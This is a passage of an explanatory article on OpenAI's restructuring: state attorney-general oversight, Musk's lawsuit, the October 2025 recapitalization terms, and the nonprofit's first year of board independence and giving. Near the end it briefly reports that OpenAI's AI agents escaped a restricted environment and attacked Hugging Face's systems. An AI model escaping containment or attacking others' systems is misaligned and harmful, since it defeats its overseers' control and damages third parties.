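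Chan Loui's April article ties the purpose closely to control, which leaves less room for separating the two. She seems to have been undecided, though. In March she said that keeping control was worthwhile only if the board could oppose management when it disagreed. If nobody believed it could, she said, a properly independent and well-resourced nonprofit outside the company might serve the purpose better.

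### Who could enforce the purpose

Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that, broadly, Delaware's attorney general oversees the nonprofit's governance and California's protects its assets. In a court proceeding to change the purpose, the relevant attorney general is a "necessary party" and is asked for a view. Either could also sue to stop the restructuring. Chan Loui thought the best result would be a negotiated deal that protected the public and that the attorneys general could support. Delaware's attorney general had already taken an interest in Musk's lawsuit and warned, around the time of a February hearing, that the parties were paying too little attention to the public.

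She worried that they might lack the money or staff for a long case against OpenAI. California law offers two rarely used ways around this. One is that the attorney general can grant a private party "relator status", which allows it to sue on the state's behalf under the attorney general's supervision. Chan Loui had seen this mostly in disputes over who was entitled to hold a government office, and not really in charity cases.

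Alternatively, a court can let a party with a special interest in the charity sue. In November Chan Loui had said that the attorney general decides whether to allow this, but in March she explained that the judge does. The judge considers whether the attorney general is failing to act, whether the assets would otherwise go unprotected, how serious the alleged misconduct is, and whether the remedy would serve the charity's purposes. She mentioned a Hawaii case she knew through Horwitz, in which the courts let a group of neighbours defend a trust's land against a food concession even though the attorney general was on the other side. She imagined a foundation concerned with AI safety playing a similar role in OpenAI's case.

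On 9 April a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders asked California's attorney general to act. Their *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) argued that OpenAI had failed to protect assets that California law treats as held in charitable trust. OpenAI replied in May that the nonprofit's assets consisted mainly of its stake in the business, and that nobody had diverted them. The nonprofit had transferred other assets to the business in 2019, but at fair market value, according to an independent valuation. This may well answer a complaint about missing property, but it does not address the argument about purpose, since a charity can keep all its assets and still use them for something other than its charitable purpose.

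The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, had a smaller role. It grants charities their tax exemption and can withdraw it, but Chan Loui doubted that the exemption had cost the government much. The business had apparently made no profit to tax, and if its commercial products became profitable, the for-profit subsidiary would owe tax in the ordinary way. OpenAI had made its important promises to the public and the two states, so she expected the states to decide the matter.

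### Musk's lawsuit and the March ruling

Elon Musk, who had given the nonprofit about $44 million in its early years, argued in federal court that OpenAI had taken his money on the understanding that it would remain a charity. He asked the judge to block the restructuring until a trial. To win on this claim he needed standing, the legal right to bring it, which a donation alone does not give. Chan Loui summarised California's statute as letting the charity itself, its members, officers and directors, and the attorney general sue over a breach of charitable trust, along with anyone who has a contractual or property interest in the assets, such as a donor entitled to take a gift back. Musk had left the board long before, so he had to show that his donations came with something like a contract.

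On 4 March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring. To get a preliminary injunction, Musk had to show that he was likely to win, but she called the question of whether his donations had created a charitable trust a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). She found the emails between Musk and OpenAI's founders "highly suggestive" but not enough. Courthouse News reported that there was no contract or gift agreement, although the judge rejected OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" of specific commitments to Musk.

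The rest of the ruling was less favourable to OpenAI. The judge wrote that if a trust did exist, fairness would favour Musk, because Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had said they did not intend to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. Local News Matters quoted her as agreeing that "significant and irreparable harm" occurs when public money funds a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. She offered to hear the charitable claim that autumn; the full case might otherwise not have been heard until 2027 or 2028.

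Chan Loui discussed the order two days later in her third interview with 80,000 Hours. She was not surprised that Musk had lost, but considered the decision "a big deal". She also thought it confused Musk's right to sue with the charitable status of OpenAI's assets. Whether he had something like a contract affected only his right to sue. The assets were charitable regardless of the emails, because of the commitments OpenAI had made to the public, which was why it had to register with California. Musk could therefore lose completely without weakening the case against the restructuring. She was also puzzled by the judge's attention to federal tax benefits, since she thought only the tax agency could take a position on them.

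Wiblin suggested that the judge had written so forcefully in order to prompt the attorneys general to step in. Chan Loui called this "very plausible", though neither of them could know the judge's motive.

The order also put the nonprofit's directors on notice. Chan Loui said that they could be sued for breach of fiduciary duty if they went ahead, but that liability insurance would probably protect them if they had studied the matter carefully and not acted recklessly. There were already signs that the board was reconsidering: the Financial Times had reported that it might give the nonprofit special voting rights, partly to fend off hostile takeovers. Chan Loui said this "almost sounds like a reversal" if the rights were broad enough.

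Musk had meanwhile asked California's attorney general for relator status. The office refused in a decision it served on 14 April, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The supervising deputy, Caitlin Noble, wrote that the request did not serve Californians' overall interest, that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use, and that a relator generally has no personal stake (quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI*, 2025). Musk had bid $97.4 billion for those assets two months earlier, which made the objection hard to answer.

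According to OpenAI (2026), the federal court also dismissed three claims that Musk had brought for the nonprofit's benefit, ruling that he had no standing to seek remedies on its behalf. He could still pursue his own claims, including the one over his donations, which went to trial in 2026. Only the two attorneys general could bring the public's claim, unless one of them deputised somebody else or a court found that another party had a special interest.

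## The May 2025 reversal and the October 2025 recapitalization

On 5 May 2025 Altman and Taylor announced that the nonprofit would keep control of OpenAI after all. The business would still become a PBC and lose its profit cap, but the nonprofit would control the PBC and own a large share of it. The change followed "engagement and prompting" by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Altman conceded it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a fully normal company.

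Chan Loui called the decision a "great result" in one of the interviews listed by the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits, but added that much depended on the details. The next day, in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, she told Wiblin she thought it was a big deal, because the nonprofit had always meant to influence AGI from inside the company that built it. But she asked, "The words are great, but what's going to back that up?" OpenAI had described the nonprofit as a "large" shareholder, and she would have expected the company to say so right away if the nonprofit were going to be the largest shareholder or hold a majority.

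An OpenAI spokesman then said that the nonprofit would have a majority of the votes however many shares it owned. This partly answered Chan Loui's question, but not Horwitz's. In Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025), Horwitz asked how the nonprofit's purpose would still control the business if the nonprofit only appointed directors and decided whether the company went public. The company would pay those directors, and they would have a financial reason to maximise its profits, whoever had chosen them.

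### Directing a company and owning shares in it

Under the old structure, the nonprofit owned the general partner, so its board could give the business direct orders. It could cancel a project or delay a model, as well as replace the chief executive. In a corporation, shareholders elect directors, who run the company. A shareholder who dislikes a decision can usually do little except try to replace the people who made it.

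Wiblin thought this change would substantially weaken the nonprofit. Chan Loui replied that a contract or a special class of shares could restore much of what it was losing. The nonprofit could own a minority of the company and still have the right to make certain decisions. She thought investors should accept this, because they were getting ordinary shares and the nonprofit did not need a say over every product. She said that if they refused, OpenAI did not intend to develop AGI in the way it claimed.

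Wiblin also argued that the loss might be small, because owners rarely interfere in particular business decisions and mostly exercise control by threatening to remove the chief executive. Chan Loui thought a power to stop or slow a particular piece of work would be more practical. The events of November 2023 support her view. Staff are less likely to resign over a delayed model than over a dismissed chief executive, so directors might actually use the smaller power.

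She asked that the nonprofit control decisions about safe development regardless of its shareholding. She also asked that most of its directors have no stake in OpenAI's success, even an indirect one such as an interest in a business partner, and suggested that an outside body with no commercial interest might fill some seats. Finally, she said the board needed its own money and experts, and full and candid information from the company, which the 2023 board had lacked.

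Chan Loui thought the attorneys general had the most influence before the deal closed. They supervise the charity but not the PBC, so afterward they would have to act through the nonprofit. If badly drafted contracts left the nonprofit unable to direct the company, an order from the attorneys general to do its job would achieve little.

### OpenAI's letter to California

On 15 May OpenAI's lawyers set out the plan in their letter to Bonta, while noting that some details were still undecided. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company.

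These powers are substantial, but like those Horwitz had described, they largely involve choosing people and approving rare, large transactions. The lawyers did not mention any right to decide how OpenAI developed or released a model. They confirmed that the PBC's directors would have the usual duty to balance the mission against other interests.

The lawyers argued that OpenAI was not planning a sale or a conversion, because the nonprofit would keep control of the business. On this view, nobody owed the nonprofit a payment for losing control, and Musk's $97.4 billion bid was irrelevant. The lawyers also argued that the hospital conversions of the 1990s were poor precedents, partly because the state had relied on a statute specific to health facilities.

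This is a good answer if the nonprofit really has control. Otherwise, the nonprofit would be giving up for nothing the asset that Chan Loui and Horwitz had most wanted it to be paid for.

The lawyers cited Mozilla, whose foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser, as an example of an ordinary arrangement of this kind. The comparison is only partly apt, because Google and Yahoo were commercial partners of Mozilla's company, while OpenAI's investors and employees would own most of OpenAI.

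### The October terms

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025, and Jennings announced the same day that she would not object. Her office had spent more than a year on its review and had hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Bonta's office had reached an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

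The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares in the PBC. These shares give the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that vote on directors.

The safety terms go well beyond the May letter. On safety and security matters, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions in this area. It can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On all other matters, the PBC's directors still balance the mission against other interests.

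OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California. He cannot veto these changes, so he would have to negotiate or go to court to stop them. He can hire experts to review them at the nonprofit's expense. Horwitz had told Axios in May that OpenAI should pay for its own oversight, "because the entity has all the money". The memorandum applies that idea to major transactions but not to routine supervision, for which Bonta meets members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year and senior company staff every quarter.

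Horwitz reacted favourably. The Financial Times quoted her on 30 October, and the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits summarises her as saying that California's agreement included key provisions ensuring that the mission guides OpenAI's operations. The center lists many of Chan Loui's earlier interviews but no comment from her on the October terms. Readers can still compare her requests from May with what the attorneys general obtained.

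### Control over safety

The terms come closest to meeting her first request. The committee's power to halt a release is almost exactly the one she had described, to stop or slow down particular work. The mission-only rule also protects the PBC's directors from a shareholder who sues them for putting safety ahead of profit, a risk Wiblin had raised with her. OpenAI also kept its Charter, although Chan Loui had doubted that the company would ever act on the Charter's promise to stop competing with a project close to AGI.

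The main uncertainty is what counts as a safety issue, which the memorandum does not define. Withholding a dangerous model clearly qualifies, but developing the next model faster to beat a competitor might not. Chan Loui and Horwitz had argued that the nonprofit's purpose was never to win a race. If the directors treat a decision to speed up as commercial, they can again consider shareholders' interests.

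According to Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the April open letter, the mission took priority over profit in every decision under the old structure, would have done so in none under the December 2024 plan, and has done so only on safety and security since the October recapitalization. The campaign also noted that the nonprofit is not the only party that can dismiss PBC directors. This may matter less than it seems, because only the nonprofit can appoint their replacements.

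The nonprofit also lost its power to end Microsoft's rights by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, reports that Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models that an independent panel has verified as AGI. An outside panel may be fairer than a board under commercial pressure in judging whether OpenAI has reached AGI, but that finding no longer ends Microsoft's access.

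### Independence, money and information

Chan Loui's request for independent directors had less success. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning they have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. This test is broader than OpenAI's old one, which covered only equity, but the PBC's board decides for itself who passes. The memorandum sets no such test for the nonprofit's directors and requires only that, within a year, at least two of them, including the safety committee's chair, serve on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. No outside body appoints directors to either board.

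The same people can therefore fill most seats on both boards. A director of both organisations must now put the mission first when acting for the nonprofit and balance it against shareholders' interests when acting for the PBC. OpenAI could reply that a single board had governed everything since 2019, but that board had only one duty, to the charitable purpose. The memorandum deals with the dual role through annual training on both sets of duties, which the PBC's own compliance officer helps to provide.

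Chan Loui's third request was partly met. The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. But the staff are the company's employees, and she had wanted the board to have its own experts. The chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend all PBC board meetings and receives the information its directors receive, which helps only if management is candid with those directors.

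### A quarter of the company

The nonprofit received about 26% of the PBC. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the stake at about $130 billion and said the nonprofit would get more equity if the company reached a valuation milestone. Microsoft's 27% stake was slightly larger, so Chan Loui had been right to notice that OpenAI avoided the word "largest".

The $130 billion stake is above Musk's bid and far above the $37 billion to $80 billion that she had heard in 2024. Most of the difference from the 2024 figures comes from OpenAI's valuation, which had risen from $157 billion to $500 billion. Those figures were about 24% to 51% of the company's value at the time. The same percentages of $500 billion would be roughly $118 billion to $255 billion, which puts $130 billion near the bottom of the range.

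The stake is also close to the 25% that OpenAI had reportedly considered in October 2024, when it planned to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit therefore appears to have kept its powers over the board and safety without accepting a smaller stake. It did give up its claim to all profits above the investors' cap. Chan Loui had said in May that this was "not a bad deal" if the nonprofit got enough in return, by which she meant control over the charitable purpose.

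The price therefore depends on how much control the nonprofit really has, because it was owed payment for control only if it gave control up. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, estimated in October 2024 that control alone was worth at least $30 billion, according to The Markup (2025). Horwitz and colleagues had mentioned 20% to 40% of company value, which would have been $100 billion to $200 billion a year later.

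Weissman thought it did not, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory". Other experts and advocates, quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, called the nonprofit's control nominal and said there were many ways the company could end up making the decisions. Their criticism is mostly about whether the directors will use their powers, which no contract can guarantee. Aprill had said much the same in May, when she said that the rules and structure can all be right, but "it comes down to the board doing its duty".

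### The trial and the first year

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. The American Bazaar reported that shortly before the trial, OpenAI had written to both attorneys general that Musk was seeking more than $100 billion in damages from the nonprofit itself. As the trial opened, Horwitz described OpenAI as "an enormous tail on a tiny dog", meaning that the business had far outgrown the charity that was supposed to direct it. Chan Loui and Aprill also commented on the case in the press.

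Musk was suing over his own donations, so the case did not directly test whether the attorneys general had obtained good terms for the public. By October 2026, the case had not undone those terms, and the Foundation still controlled the PBC. That month, critics of the restructuring published the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) on the agreement's first year.

But the trial did produce evidence about the directors' independence. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the trial showed that Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. About two months after the October agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares. Taylor runs a company that partners with OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers had listed D'Angelo and Taylor as independent in their May 2025 letter.

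The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing. Whether they are right depends on who took part in the decisions and whether OpenAI got fair terms, which no one can tell from the shareholdings alone. But Chan Loui had wanted the new rules to exclude these indirect interests, and the directors kept their seats.

By October 2026, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the PBC's board. The exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. OpenAI had met the requirement with someone who knows the subject well, but the nine directors on both boards could still outvote the other two.

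Christiano was appointed soon after a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a restricted environment in July and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general opened an investigation. The safety committee's best-known power, to halt a release, does little to prevent harm that happens before release. The committee can also oversee development, but to do so it has to know what is happening inside the company. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain doubted that a handful of part-time directors could do this.

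The Foundation has become the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025, which put its equity in OpenAI at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. If the Foundation still owned 26% of the company, those rights brought its total interest to about 31%.

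The nonprofit gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 0.025% of those assets. It had started the year with only about $14 million and received its new shares in late October, so 2025 is not a fair test of its giving. Still, Chan Loui and Wiblin had worried that it would hold valuable shares but have little cash to spend.

The first grants, $40.5 million without conditions, went to more than 200 community organisations, including churches, food banks and after-school programmes, according to Vox. Few of these have an obvious connection to AGI. Chan Loui had said in May 2025 that she did not mind such giving if it came on top of the nonprofit's main purpose.

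The Foundation's later plans fit that purpose better. The OpenAI Foundation now lists three initial programmes, including curing diseases and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits. It also hired more staff in 2026. But any wealthy foundation could pay for safety research. Catherine Bracy, who leads the advocacy group TechEquity, told Vox that the nonprofit and the company are "never going to make a decision that is bad for the company".
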